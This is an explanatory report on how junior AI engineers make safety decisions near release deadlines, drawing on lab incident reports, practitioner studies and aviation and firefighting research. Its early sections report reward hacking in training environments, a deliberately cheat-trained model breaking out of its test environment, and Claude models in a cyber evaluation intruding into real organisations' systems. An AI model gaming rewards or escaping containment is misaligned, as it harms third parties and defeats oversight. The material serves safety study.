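# How junior AI engineers make safety decisions under deadline pressure, and what helps them

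## The decisions junior engineers make before an AI release

Companies such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, release new AI models several times a year. Before each release, their staff train the model, test it for dangerous abilities, add protections against misuse and decide whether to release it to the public. Senior people make that final decision, but they rely on many smaller choices, such as how to set up a test or whether to spend another day investigating an odd result. Junior engineers make some of these choices, often close to the release date, when experienced colleagues have little time.

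A *safety-relevant decision* is a choice in building, testing or releasing an AI system that changes the chance or size of harm. An engineer can make one without noticing, for example by leaving a default setting in place.

### Who counts as junior

The term *junior engineer* covers anyone in the first few years of practice, or new to the work, who cannot alone decide to release a system. The definition includes both experience and authority, and people often have one without the other. Someone fresh from a doctorate may know more than her manager about how a model behaves but never have seen a test give a false result. A programmer with fifteen years in web software may be a beginner at testing AI models.

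Technical skill can hide a lack of experience. In a study of how its own staff use Claude, Anthropic (2025) quotes a security engineer who called one of the model's proposed solutions "really smart in the dangerous way" and compared it to what a very talented junior engineer might suggest. Only someone with experience would have seen the problem.

The help a junior engineer needs may depend on whether they lack experience or authority. An engineer who lacks experience may fail to notice a hazard and needs advice or training, while one who lacks authority may notice the hazard but be unable to delay the release.

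### The steps of a release

The steps of an AI release are, roughly in order, training, evaluation, safeguards, review, staged rollout and monitoring. They overlap, since testing starts before training ends.

Much of a model's later training uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task in a software environment, a program scores the attempt, and the training process strengthens whatever earned a high score. A badly built environment rewards cheating. Automated monitors flag suspect environments, and a person then decides whether each flag is a real fault or a false alarm. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that reviewers wrongly dismissed some flags, which kept flawed environments in training for too long. By that spring, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could vet them. It froze changes for about a month and found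 problems in over 10% of the environments in use. To study the combined effect of such faults, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, that model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other systems.

An *evaluation* is a test of what an AI model can do or tends to do, before or after release. To measure hacking skill, for example, testers put the model in a closed network and ask it to break into a fictional target. Somebody has to make sure that the network is closed. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a case in which nobody made sure. Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm whose test environment it was using, had misunderstood each other about internet access. Claude's instructions stated that it had no access, but it did, and Claude models broke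 into the systems of three real organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April. Neither company noticed until July, when Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs after a similar disclosure by OpenAI. By September Anthropic had counted four incidents. It had concluded in July that checking every route to the internet beforehand, and watching the logs live, would have revealed the problem sooner. A second-year engineer could probably do either, if they had the time and clearly understood that it was their job.

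Evaluations also fail for reasons unrelated to the model, such as a crashed server, and an engineer decides whether to run them again. Rerunning is sensible when the first run was broken, but misleading when only the bad results get a second try. Suppose a model that should fail a test passes it by luck one time in four. Over three attempts, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.75³, or about 58%. An engineer who tries up to three times and reports only the passing run will therefore probably report a pass, perhaps in good faith.

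Safeguards are the protections around the finished model. Anthropic's public models have classifiers, filters that check requests and answers and block, for instance, attempts to write malicious software. Typically, a classifier scores each exchange, and an engineer sets the threshold above which the system blocks it. A lower threshold stops more attackers but also blocks more people with honest reasons to ask. Shortly before a release, blocked testers are already complaining, while the attacks that a looser filter would let through haven't happened yet.

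At review, someone reads the test results and decides whether to release the model. The company may make this step a *launch gate*, which stops the release until the model meets stated conditions or a named person approves. A junior engineer cannot approve the release, but may well write the summary that the approver reads. The engineer then makes a safety-relevant decision when choosing whether to mention a gap in the testing in the first paragraph or in an appendix.

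In a staged release, the company gives the model to a few users first. Anthropic lets some early-access partners use versions with weaker cyber safeguards, partly for defensive security work, so somebody has to check which accounts receive which version. Monitoring means recording what the model does and flagging events for people to review. A junior engineer may have to decide how much of the record to read. Until the summer of 2026, Anthropic watched some high-risk evaluations live but mostly ran automated reviews on a sample of the transcripts afterwards.

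Anthropic's accounts do not give the rank of the people who made these choices. The claim that junior engineers make similar choices is an inference from the large amount of detailed, technical work involved.

### Deadlines and thin senior support

Calvin French-Owen, a former startup founder who joined OpenAI in May 2024 and left about a year later, gives one insider's view of a deadline in *Reflections on OpenAI* (2025). OpenAI aimed to launch a coding agent, a program that writes software largely by itself, during 2025. By February it had several prototypes, and the staff felt pressure to release a product. A merged team then built Codex in seven weeks from the first line of code. French-Owen worked until eleven or midnight most nights and worked most weekends. On the last night, five people stayed up until four in the morning to deploy the software, and the announcement and livestream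 followed at eight. Once a livestream is scheduled, running a test that needs three more days means postponing the launch.

Competition is one reason for such dates. French-Owen recalls colleagues paying close attention to Meta, Google and Anthropic. A year later the rivalry was more intense. OpenAI set its newest model on a famous mathematics problem after seeing rumours that Anthropic had already solved it, according to Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis*. Both companies were also preparing to sell shares to the public. Executives can then use the date itself as an argument. When two OpenAI employees raised worries about the monitoring of tests, executives answered that the models had to come out on time, according to a New York Times report carried by DT Next. Companies do sometimes abandon a planned date. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI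 safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, reported that OpenAI shelved the launch of its GPT-6.1 Astra model in the autumn of 2026 after the model failed the company's own safety tests.

Limited computing time adds to the deadline pressure. Evaluations need the same costly chips as training and other teams' tests, so engineers may have to wait to repeat one. French-Owen writes that almost every other expense was trivial next to the cost of chips. The company decides which jobs run first, however. In August 2026 OpenAI still had many training and evaluation jobs for its Astra models on hold until they met stricter security rules, and it was moving safety and alignment work to the front of the queue.

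Senior help is scarce partly because the companies hire so fast. OpenAI grew from a little over 1,000 people to more than 3,000 during French-Owen's year there, and by the end of it he was in the top 30% by length of service. Anthropic looks similar. After only two years there, Mello had been at the company longer than 86.5% of its full-time staff, according to *Saying Goodbye*, Mello's farewell note to colleagues in mid-2026. Length of service is a rough measure of experience, since many recruits have already worked elsewhere for years; French-Owen mentions a steady flow of engineers from Meta. But these recruits can give good advice on software in general and still not know how their new company's test tools tend to fail.

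Teams preparing launches in parallel compete for the experienced people who remain. When the Codex team needed help to make its date, two seasoned ChatGPT engineers arrived the next day. French-Owen presents this as an example of flexibility, which it was for Codex, but he doesn't say how the loan affected the engineers' original team. His account also doesn't show how junior engineers cope at that speed, because he describes the Codex group as senior and thinks the sprint would have failed otherwise. Transfers made for safety can have a similar side effect. In 2026 Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, where at least some of them were presumably new to the work.

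AI tools raise the pace further. OpenAI's agents now produce more than three days' worth of research for every day its human researchers work, according to Fortune (2026). Unless checking speeds up too, each experienced person has more to check.

A newer insider account is much more critical than French-Owen's. David Robinson led transparency work on OpenAI's *safety team*, the staff whose main job is to find, measure or reduce the harm an AI system could do. He resigned in October 2026 and wrote that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without the care he thinks necessary. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in research and testing and working more with outside testers. After three and a half years, Robinson was "among the longest-tenured employees", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). He quit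 in protest and so has reasons to stress the worst, but French-Owen, who left on good terms, admired the company and thought outsiders underrated its safety work, describes much the same speed. French-Owen adds that some teams sprinted all the time and others kept a steady pace.

### An invented example

The following case and its numbers are invented. Two evenings before a release, a second-year engineer is compiling the results of an evaluation in which a model attempted a task 1,000 times inside a sealed test environment. Every attempt has a score, and the scores look fine. However, the monitoring software, which records each step the model takes, captured only 600 of the attempts. A rerun would take three days, and her team lead is busy with another launch.

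How much the missing records matter depends on why they are missing. If the software dropped runs at random and the 600 remaining records show nothing alarming, she can be 95% confident that alarming behaviour occurs in no more than about 0.5% of runs. A thousand clean records would have lowered that limit to 0.3%, so she has lost little. But the software may fail on long runs. The missing 400 would then be the ones in which the model kept trying, and the 600 clean records would be poor evidence about them. She might be able to find out which explanation is right by spending an hour or two comparing the lengths of the runs, but she may not think to do so.

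She can't move the date. She can keep quiet, mention the gap in her write-up, look into the missing runs, or pass the problem to someone with more experience or authority (*escalation*). Nobody else knows yet, so in practice the decision is hers until she tells someone, although the company never meant to give it to her.

### What kinds of evidence exist

There is little direct evidence on how junior engineers at the leading laboratories make these decisions. Anthropic's study of its own staff, which surveyed 132 engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them, comes closer than most. One senior engineer said that AI tools make juniors bolder in the projects they take on, and another said that juniors now come with questions less often. But both remarks come from seniors, the answers were not anonymous, and the study was about the use of AI at work and touched on safety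 decisions only in passing. The rest of what is known from inside the laboratories comes from company incident reports, press investigations and former employees. These sources can establish that something happened, but they are a poor guide to how often it happens.

Researchers in aviation, medicine, spaceflight and nuclear power have studied junior staff, rank and time pressure for decades, and far more closely than researchers in AI have. Because their findings come from other kinds of work, each needs an argument for why it should hold in a software team.

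*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 peer-reviewed studies of how industry AI practitioners in general handle fairness, privacy, safety and related concerns. Of these, 106 used interviews, with 27 participants on average, while 28 used surveys and 26 used workshops. About four in five included participants from the United States, and only nine included anyone from Asia. Only two ran controlled experiments. The research therefore describes in detail what practitioners say about their work, but provides much less evidence about which changes would lead them to act differently.

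## What studies of AI practitioners say about deadlines and authority

Technology companies use the term *responsible AI* for the work of making AI systems fair, private, explainable and safe. Researchers have only recently begun to ask the people who do this work about their experience. Deng and colleagues reviewed 161 studies of this kind, including two from 2019 and 49 from 2024, and much of the evidence on AI practitioners working under deadlines comes from these studies.

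The reviewers started with 45 papers they already knew. Between October 2024 and August 2025, they searched four computer science databases for terms such as "fairness", "safety" and "red teaming". They then searched specialised databases such as PubMed, reading only the first 300 results for each query, and followed citations from paper to paper until they found nothing new. They included only papers with evidence gathered from people who build AI in industry, and excluded papers that only proposed a tool, as well as studies of ordinary software.

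This method probably caught most of the academic literature, but it leaves out incident reports and resignation letters. The reviewers also belong to the field they reviewed, since all nine had written papers that qualified and five work at Microsoft Research. Most of the papers concern older kinds of machine learning, such as models that predict an outcome from past data, and few concern the generative models behind products like ChatGPT. Deng and colleagues name OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind as places researchers still need to study.

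### What improved after 2019

Between 2019 and 2022, many developers told researchers that they had never considered fairness or explainability relevant to their own work. Some believed that their systems raised no such issues. In later studies, people in most roles could explain why fairness and explainability mattered. Part of the change may be due to sampling, since most of the later studies had new participants. But Vaast, whose study is in the review, interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they too described a growing concern with ethics in the industry.

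*Fairness testing*, which checks whether a system works worse for some groups than for others, once depended on luck and personal enthusiasm. In one early study, developers discovered bias "by happenstance". From about 2023, researchers met teams with established test procedures and staff hired to do this testing. Some companies now count good documentation towards an employee's performance targets.

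Routines such as standing tests probably help junior engineers most. Someone who joins a team with a standing test can run it without having to persuade colleagues to spend time on it. A deadline can still cut the test short.

### Testing on someone else's schedule

More than 120 of the 161 papers report that companies give responsible AI lower priority than other development work. One reason is that the team building the model or product usually chooses the launch date and budget, and the people testing it have to work within them. Suppose a team plans two weeks of testing, but building the system takes a week and a half longer than expected. If the launch date doesn't move, the testers have two or three working days left. They will have time to run the automated tests and report the scores, but not to read the model's answers one by one or design a new test for a weakness that someone noticed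 on the first day.

In two studies from the review (Lancaster et al., 2024; Smith et al., 2025), practitioners also said that unreasonable time limits held them to superficial checks for bias when they could have done deeper analysis. A superficial check still produces a score, which can mislead an approver who doesn't know what the testers skipped.

Managers also tend to assign engineers to the model first, and leaders resist when testers ask for more time if the extra work would delay a launch. Some practitioners say colleagues avoid responsible AI for these reasons and choose projects with better resources. Others fear their own work is turning into form-filling.

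Startups find all this harder because they may be struggling to stay in business, while large companies can usually spare some people for testing. Crockett and colleagues (2021) found that practitioners at small firms knew why bias checks mattered but had little capacity for them. A junior engineer at a startup may also have no specialist to consult when in doubt. The leading laboratories have features of both startups and large companies. OpenAI has thousands of employees and dedicated safety staff, yet it built Codex in seven weeks.

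The figure of 120 needs some caution because it counts papers, so an interview study with a dozen participants weighs as much as a survey of a thousand. Many researchers also set out to ask about obstacles, and most employees in any department would say they lack time. The review gives inconsistent numbers for the share of papers with American participants, about 80% in one passage and 38% in another. Even so, researchers using several methods reported the same conflict from 2019 to 2025, which suggests that participants were not just complaining. There is little evidence on how much a given deadline harms an evaluation, because only three of the papers used contextual inquiry, in which researchers watch people at work.

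This research is also mostly about fairness and privacy. Tests for dangerous abilities may fare better under deadline pressure, because a laboratory that has publicly promised to test a model's hacking skill before release can't easily drop the test. But the promise doesn't determine how many days the testers get, or whether anyone has time to investigate an odd result.

### Awareness without agency

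Engineers complain about more than a lack of time. Vlasceanu, Jay and Collins (2026), in *Structural Barriers to the Ethical Agency of Engineers*, interviewed AI and software engineers at startups, large technology companies, financial firms and universities. They used grounded theory, building their categories from what interviewees said instead of starting with a hypothesis. Their central category is "ethical awareness without ethical agency", meaning that engineers recognise the harm their systems could do, and often want to prevent it, but can't act on this awareness. They report this pattern across all their participants, regardless of experience, employer or speciality.

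They give five causes:

- Companies divide the work so finely that an engineer far from the users sees little of the harm.
- Tools and checklists take the place of ethical thought.
- Leaders reward speed over rigour.
- Commercial pressure wears down people's motivation over time.
- Engineers have to make ethical judgements without the training for them.

The University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (2026) reports that engineers in a study could readily name problems such as inaccurate outputs and unfair automated decisions. Many also described safeguards they wanted to add but felt unable to. Vlasceanu, who led the study, describes workplaces where raising concerns "costs you professionally".

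The phrase "without agency" covers both engineers whose managers overrule their concerns and engineers who never raise concerns because they expect to be overruled. These situations call for different remedies. One participant thought that all of the concerns were valid and that "none of them get raised", which sounds like the second situation. Having seen what happened to colleagues, the engineers may well be right about how managers would respond, but interviews with engineers alone can't confirm it.

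The study is good evidence that engineers know and care about harm in general, but weaker evidence that they spot particular hazards in their own work. An engineer who can list the well-known risks of AI in an hour-long interview about ethics might still not notice, two evenings before a release, that the monitoring software had failed on the longest test runs.

The abstract does not state how many people were interviewed, and the team plans a larger survey to test the findings on a broader group of engineers. The technology workers in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), whose job was to bring ethics into product development, also described a gap between company policy and practice. *From Dual-Use Awareness to Dual-Use Agency*, which is about civilian AI research that ends up in military and surveillance systems, similarly argues that researchers often have no control over how others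 deploy their work, however well they understand the risk.

If the Manchester finding also holds for experienced engineers, promotion alone won't solve the problem, because a senior engineer may have more influence over a test but still be unable to change the launch date.

### Who can afford to object

In *It's about power*, Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) looked more closely at what happens after an engineer develops a concern. In the summer of 2022, they asked software engineers whether they had ever had ethical concerns about a system they had to work on. They collected 115 survey responses and interviewed 21 respondents. Military uses came up most often, in 17 responses, followed by privacy (14), advertising (13) and surveillance (11).

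The concerns ranged from single bugs to the purpose of a whole industry, and the broader ones were harder to resolve. But even narrow, fixable problems could get very different receptions. One engineer reported a problem in software that simulated cranes, at a time of several high-profile crane accidents. His colleagues welcomed the report, investigated and found a data-entry error. On another project, he objected to a feature that rounded off the coordinates of properties, because it could wrongly deny people flood insurance. He proposed adding a third answer, "maybe", for properties near a boundary. The client told him she didn't care, his manager threatened to fire him, and he resigned. Both problems had a technical fix, but the response seems to have depended on whether the people in charge already wanted the problem solved.

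Practitioners therefore tended to persuade others by appealing to goals the company already had. One machine learning researcher, worried about surveillance, steered his project from identifying people in pictures to the easier task of checking whether two pictures show the same person. He argued that the team was too short-staffed for the harder task. Practitioners in Deng and colleagues' review similarly win support by pointing to regulation, customer demand or the company's reputation. In the four surveys that compared priorities, practitioners ranked privacy first, which the reviewers connect to existing privacy law. Such arguments suit junior engineers because a legal requirement has the same force whoever mentions it.

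Refusal also worked sometimes. An engineer on hospital software believed that a rushed update would endanger patients. He refused to do it and told his manager to discipline or fire him, and management reconsidered whether the update was necessary. Others resisted in secret. One respondent, told to build a system for evading spam filters, deliberately built a bad one. That tactic would be dangerous in an AI release, because if an unhappy engineer ran a safety test carelessly, the company would have unreliable results and wouldn't know that anyone had objected. Some people resigned, occasionally ending a project that depended on them, but one respondent found that the company hired a replacement.

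Seniority, money and immigration status all affected what people felt able to do. One respondent said that seniority and a wide choice of other projects had made it easy to move to different work. Several could take the risk because they had savings, and one had received life insurance money after a parent's death. Another interviewee explained that Indian engineers on the American H-1B work visa often have to find a new job very quickly after losing one or leave the country, so they take whatever is available. Junior engineers probably have less money saved, but fewer of them support a family, and one interviewee said that supporting only herself had made it easier to act.

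Trust and easy access to executives encouraged some respondents to raise concerns, but others found it harder to object because the boss was friendly. One interviewee found it easier to escalate a concern when working remotely, because he cared less about his manager's opinion.

Widder and colleagues recruited people who had a concern to report, so their study can't show how common such concerns are. Only one of the 21 interviewees worked for a very large technology company at the time. The survey respondents had been coding for an average of 17 years and a minimum of four. If people with that much experience felt powerless, newcomers probably do too, but the study doesn't test this.

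A more recent survey, which deserves little weight, suggests that fear of retaliation is widespread. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a poll by Movchan Agency in which 82% of AI workers said they had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because speaking up felt professionally risky. Asked why, 42% cited fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40% cited fear of losing their shares in the company. The question covered concerns about accuracy and capability as well as safety, so the 82% may include many people who only doubted a sales claim.

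### Whether competition is to blame

Many engineers and executives blame their deadlines on rivals. *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (Frimpong, 2026) compares Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, using governance documents, public statements and reports of internal disputes. Frimpong uses *ethics suppression* to mean that a company keeps its ethics reviews but they have little effect on its decisions.

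In Frimpong's proposed mechanism, a company shortens its development because a rival is releasing faster, which leaves reviewers less time. Often the reviewers can advise against a release but not block it. Engineering, legal, policy and security staff each hold part of the responsibility, so a concern can pass between departments without anyone having to act on it. Meanwhile, the company keeps publishing its principles. Frimpong concludes that stronger competition can weaken oversight even at companies with established responsible AI practices.

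Case studies can show that this account is plausible and establish the order of events. Showing that competition caused the outcome is much harder, especially when all four companies faced intense competition from the start. If oversight weakened at all of them, the cause could also be rapid growth, unfamiliar technology or anything else they had in common. A company under little competitive pressure would be a useful comparison, because if its reviews also lost influence, competition would look less important.

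Public documents and press reports cover disputes that became visible, such as the departures of ethics researchers from Google and safety-related resignations at OpenAI. When an engineer raises a concern and a manager quietly accepts it, the public usually hears nothing, so a study of public disputes will tend to find more failures than successes.

Frimpong presents the design as exploring how organisations work, not isolating particular causes, and accepts that some companies may keep strong oversight under pressure. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra after it failed safety tests looks like an example, since the company was competing fiercely with Anthropic at the time. A stronger study would compare many launches within one company, some close to a rival's release and some not. If the company cut more tests before the launches close to a rival's release, and the models were otherwise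 similar, competition would be a much more convincing explanation for the cuts.

### Whether training would help

Vlasceanu concludes from the Manchester interviews that training individual engineers harder "is not going to make the difference". Yet more than 120 papers in Deng and colleagues' review report that even people assigned to responsible AI often lack the expertise for it, and many of those papers call for more training. More than 120 papers also report that responsible AI gets low priority. If both counts are right, at least 81 of the 161 papers reviewed, just over half, report both problems (121 + 121 − 161 = 81).

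Some failures come from a lack of knowledge. Kaur and colleagues (2020) observed data scientists using tools meant to explain a model's behaviour. The participants trusted charts they didn't fully understand and used them to explain away suspicious results. An engineer who makes that mistake would approve a faulty model even with full authority to stop it. Balayn and colleagues (2023) found practitioners who ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without knowing what each one meant, then picked measures to justify the model.

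The Manchester researchers probably mean that training achieves little while managers keep rewarding speed. They can't mean that engineers already know enough, because they list missing training among their five causes. What the training covers also matters. A course on ethical principles wouldn't have helped Kaur's data scientists much, but practice in reading those charts might have.

A survey of engineers in general, not just those in AI, roughly indicates what training might do. Goldenkoff and Cech's *Are tomorrow's engineers ready to face AI's ethical challenges?* describes responses from more than 500 working engineers. Those with formal training in ethics and public welfare were 30% more likely to have noticed an ethical issue at work and 52% more likely to have taken action. Assuming that both figures compare all trained engineers with all untrained ones, trained engineers who had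 noticed an issue were only about 17% more likely to act than untrained engineers who had noticed one (1.52 / 1.30 ≈ 1.17). Most of the difference in action is therefore explained by trained engineers being more likely to notice an issue.

That result suggests that training has some use, but the obstacles that the Manchester engineers described could still matter a great deal. The survey also doesn't show that training caused the difference, since people who already care about ethics may be more likely to choose such courses, or may remember them better.

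An experiment could separate the effects of knowledge from those of authority. Researchers could plant the same fault in the work of several dozen teams and train half of them to recognise such faults. Within each half, they could give some teams extra testing time and the right to delay the release. They would count how many teams noticed the fault, how many reported it and how many fixed it. If training increased only the number that noticed it, the Manchester team would have a strong case. The literature can't yet settle the question, because the 161 papers include only two controlled experiments.

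Many papers that call for training mean learning at work as well as courses. Madaio and colleagues (2024) found that practitioners learned responsible AI skills from mentors, peers and informal groups. Such groups may be scarce. *Excuses, Excuses*, which draws on earlier studies of AI developers, argues that developers feel responsible for their work but lack a strong community to examine their choices. A good mentor can teach a junior engineer to recognise a bad test result and can also raise the concern with someone who controls the launch date. But senior colleagues have the least time for mentoring just before a release.

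## How time pressure and inexperience change judgement

Even an engineer who knows her subject and has the authority to act can judge badly in a hurry. She has less time to gather evidence and, if she is new to the work, fewer past cases to compare the current one with. Much of the evidence on these effects comes from firefighting, aviation and offshore engineering, so applying it to AI releases requires some inference.

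### Trading accuracy for speed

People decide by weighing *cues*, pieces of information that point towards one answer or another. An engineer wondering whether a test result is sound could look at the logs, the length of the runs, last month's scores and a colleague's opinion. In a hurry, she might check only one or two of these and then do whatever she did last time. *Errors in Aviation Decision Making* (Orasanu and Martin, 1998) partly explains why. Stress reduces how much people can hold in mind and makes it harder to think of more than one explanation, so they fall back on their most familiar response. That works for common problems but can fail badly in rare ones, because few people have practised the right response.

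Psychologists call this exchange the *speed-accuracy trade-off*, and a simple model illustrates it. Suppose each cue points to the right answer 70% of the time, the cues are independent, and a person goes with the majority. She will be right 70% of the time with one cue, 84% with five and 90% with nine. Cutting the cues from nine to five lowers her accuracy by about six percentage points, and cutting them from five to one lowers it by another 14, so a little haste may do little harm. Real cues often overlap, as when two colleagues have read the same log, so extra ones usually add less than the model suggests.

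Knowing a careful method may not help someone who has no time to use it. *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988) describes two earlier experiments in which people trained in systematic decision-making did better when they had enough time, but showed no benefit from the training when time was short.

### What a shortened test costs

Tests involve the same trade-off. In this invented example, 100 of 1,000 models have a particular fault. The full test catches 80% of the faulty models but also wrongly fails 10% of the sound ones. A shorter version catches only 50% of the faulty models and wrongly fails the same share of sound ones. The table shows the results.

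| | Full test | Shortened test |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty models that fail | 80 | 50 |
| Faulty models that pass | 20 | 50 |
| Sound models that fail | 90 | 90 |
| Sound models that pass | 810 | 810 |

An engineer whose model has passed wants to know how likely it is to be faulty anyway. To find out, she divides the share of models that are faulty and pass by the share of all models that pass:

- Full test: (0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.9) = 0.02 / 0.83 ≈ 2.4%
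- Shortened test: (0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.9) = 0.05 / 0.86 ≈ 5.8%

Shortening the test more than doubles the remaining risk, but the engineer sees "pass" in both cases. The shorter test also passes more models, 86% instead of 83%, so a team that kept shortening its tests might believe its models were improving.

Shortening the test also makes failures less informative. Of the 170 models that fail the full test, 80 (47%) are faulty, compared with 50 of the 140 (36%) that fail the shortened test. A team that finds most of its alarms are false may start to dismiss them without much thought.

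Shortening a test can still be reasonable. In this example, the full test stops three more faulty models per hundred releases. If it delays every release and the company can fix whatever it finds, the delay is worthwhile when a released fault does more than about 33 times as much harm as the delay (1 / 0.03 ≈ 33). A fault that makes a model's answers too long probably does less harm than that, and one that lets the model attack other people's computers probably does far more.

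The chance of a fault after a pass also depends on how likely the fault was before the test. If that chance was 30%, perhaps because the company had trained the model in a new way, a pass on the shortened test would leave a 19% chance of a fault. A junior engineer often knows neither the starting chance nor how much a shorter test misses. An experienced colleague may have a rough sense of both without doing arithmetic.

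### How experts decide quickly

The psychologist Gary Klein studied quick judgement in the 1980s by interviewing officers who command crews at fires. In most cases the officers said they had considered only one option, although Klein and his colleagues had expected them to save time by comparing only two.

The team interviewed 26 officers, with an average of 23 years' experience, about 32 difficult incidents. These incidents included 156 decision points, where an officer could have done something else. The officers made about 78% of these decisions in under a minute. At 127 of the 156 points, they recognised the situation as a familiar type and knew what to do. They compared options at fewer than 12% of the points.

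Klein developed the *recognition-primed decision* model from these interviews. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes its steps. The commander recognises the kind of fire, and a plausible action comes to mind. He imagines carrying it out in this building. If he thinks it would work, he goes ahead. If he foresees a problem, he adjusts the plan, and if he can't fix the problem, he imagines the next most plausible action.

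Experts also recognise when something doesn't fit. An officer once led his crew into a burning house and sprayed water on what looked like the source of the fire at the back. The water had less effect than he expected, and the house was very hot but oddly quiet. He didn't know what was wrong, but he ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The main fire had been in the basement. The officer credited a "sixth sense", but Klein and colleagues think he noticed that the heat, the quiet and the water's weak effect didn't fit together as they would in a normal house fire. A newcomer who didn't know how a house fire should respond to water would have had little reason to worry. Similarly, an engineer who has run an evaluation fifty times may notice that a model finished a hard task suspiciously fast, while a newcomer sees only a good score.

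One fire in the study burned for almost a week at an oil pumping station, and the local crews had never dealt with anything like it. They compared options far more often than the other officers did, usually in a group, and eventually brought in consultants. Experts without a familiar pattern to rely on seem to need time and other people's advice, just as novices do, and both are scarce shortly before an AI release.

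The study has important limits. The researchers relied on the officers' memories, and 11 of the 32 incidents were more than three years old. They studied how officers made decisions but didn't measure how often the decisions were right. They interviewed no novices, as every officer had at least 12 years' experience. The claim that novices do worse because they know fewer patterns fits the interviews but needs other support. Some comes from a later analysis by Klein, cited by Orasanu and Martin, which found that errors in several kinds of work came mainly from lack of experience, lack of information and failure to imagine how an action would turn out.

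### Whether AI releases teach good intuition

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career showing that expert intuition is often wrong, so he and Klein expected to disagree when they wrote their paper together. They agreed, however, that a professional's intuition deserves trust if two conditions hold. Stable cues must predict what will happen, and the person must have had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn them. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, also describe a consensus that such expertise develops only under certain conditions.

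Nurses in newborn intensive care can meet both conditions. Some can tell that a baby has a dangerous infection before the blood test is positive, because the infection has early signs and the nurses have seen many sick babies. Stock pickers don't meet them, because any public information that predicted a share's price would already have changed it.

People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to predict which patients would develop typhoid. He was infecting them himself, because he checked his hunches by feeling their tongues without washing his hands.

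Kahneman and Klein don't discuss AI releases, but parts of an AI engineer's work seem to meet their conditions for reliable intuition. Evaluation runs tend to crash for a limited number of reasons. An engineer may see dozens of crashes in a month, and a rerun often shows within hours whether she guessed the cause correctly. After a year, her hunches about what caused a crash are probably somewhat reliable.

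Judging whether a model is safe to release is hard to learn. A company releases several models a year, so an engineer in her second year has seen only a handful of releases. Each model differs from the last, and a warning sign in one may mean nothing in the next. Feedback is also slow. For example, Anthropic took months to notice its models' break-ins. If an engineer ignores an odd result and no harm follows, she may conclude that such results are harmless when she was just lucky.

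Senior engineers have seen more releases, but many of those involved older and weaker models. They may also be expert in one part of the job and not in another, a common pattern that Kahneman and Klein call *fractionated expertise*. Someone who is excellent at finding software bugs may feel just as sure about how a model will behave in public, with much less reason. Confidence doesn't help them tell which hunches are good, because people feel confident about bad ones too.

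An engineer's hunches may still be useful if she is more willing to act on a feeling that something is wrong than on a feeling that everything is fine. Investigating a suspected problem often takes only an hour or two, while skipping a check because everything seems fine could have far worse consequences if she is wrong.

Experienced people can also teach others some of the cues they use. The intensive care nurses couldn't at first explain how they recognised infections. Researchers asked them about particular cases and identified a set of signs. Some were new to the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults. The researchers then built a training programme for new nurses. An AI company could question its best evaluators in the same way, although their cues might go out of date much faster than the signs of illness in babies.

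### Keeping to a plan when the facts have changed

Experience protects people less once they have committed to a plan. Aviation researchers call a decision to stick with the original plan despite signs that conditions have changed a *plan continuation error*. A typical case is a crew that continues towards a runway as a storm moves in.

Judith Orasanu and her colleagues at NASA found the pattern in accident records, starting with the US National Transportation Safety Board's *A Review of Flightcrew-Involved, Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers* (1994). The review covered 37 airline accidents from 1978 to 1990 in which the Board had cited the crew's actions as a cause or contributing factor. Poor tactical decisions contributed to 25 of them. Orasanu, Fischer and Davison (2002), in *Risk Perception*, report that about three-quarters of these decision errors were plan continuation errors. They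 also cite an analysis of bad-weather accidents in private and small commercial flying, 62% of which involved the same error.

American Airlines Flight 1420, which crashed while landing at Little Rock, Arkansas, in 1999, shows how the error can develop. According to slides by NASA (2009), the flight left Dallas more than two hours late. The crew saw storms on radar about 15 miles from Little Rock and judged that they had time to land. They then received a series of worsening wind reports. They discussed whether it was legal to land in such wind, but not whether to continue the approach. A release team could make a similar mistake by spending its last evening on whether a score meets the written threshold, without asking whether the new results make the release a bad idea.

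Orasanu and Martin suggest four reasons why crews carry on with a plan. Conditions often worsen gradually, so no single sign seems serious enough to justify changing it. Crews underestimate the risk, especially if they have taken it before without harm. Safety conflicts with being on time or keeping a colleague's good opinion. And people under pressure may not think through what will happen if they continue. All four seem likely in an AI company, where, for example, a team may have released several models with minor gaps in testing and seen no harm from any of them.

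People who care about safety can still find that it conflicts with other goals. When Orasanu and colleagues asked pilots at a large American airline what came to mind when they thought about risk, 79% of the answers concerned physical safety. But the pilots said their everyday decisions more often involved risks to schedules, costs and careers. When asked what had made a past decision difficult, captains mentioned uncertainty, workload and time pressure far more than first officers, who are second in command. Nearly half of the first officers' answers were about professional and social matters, including their careers.

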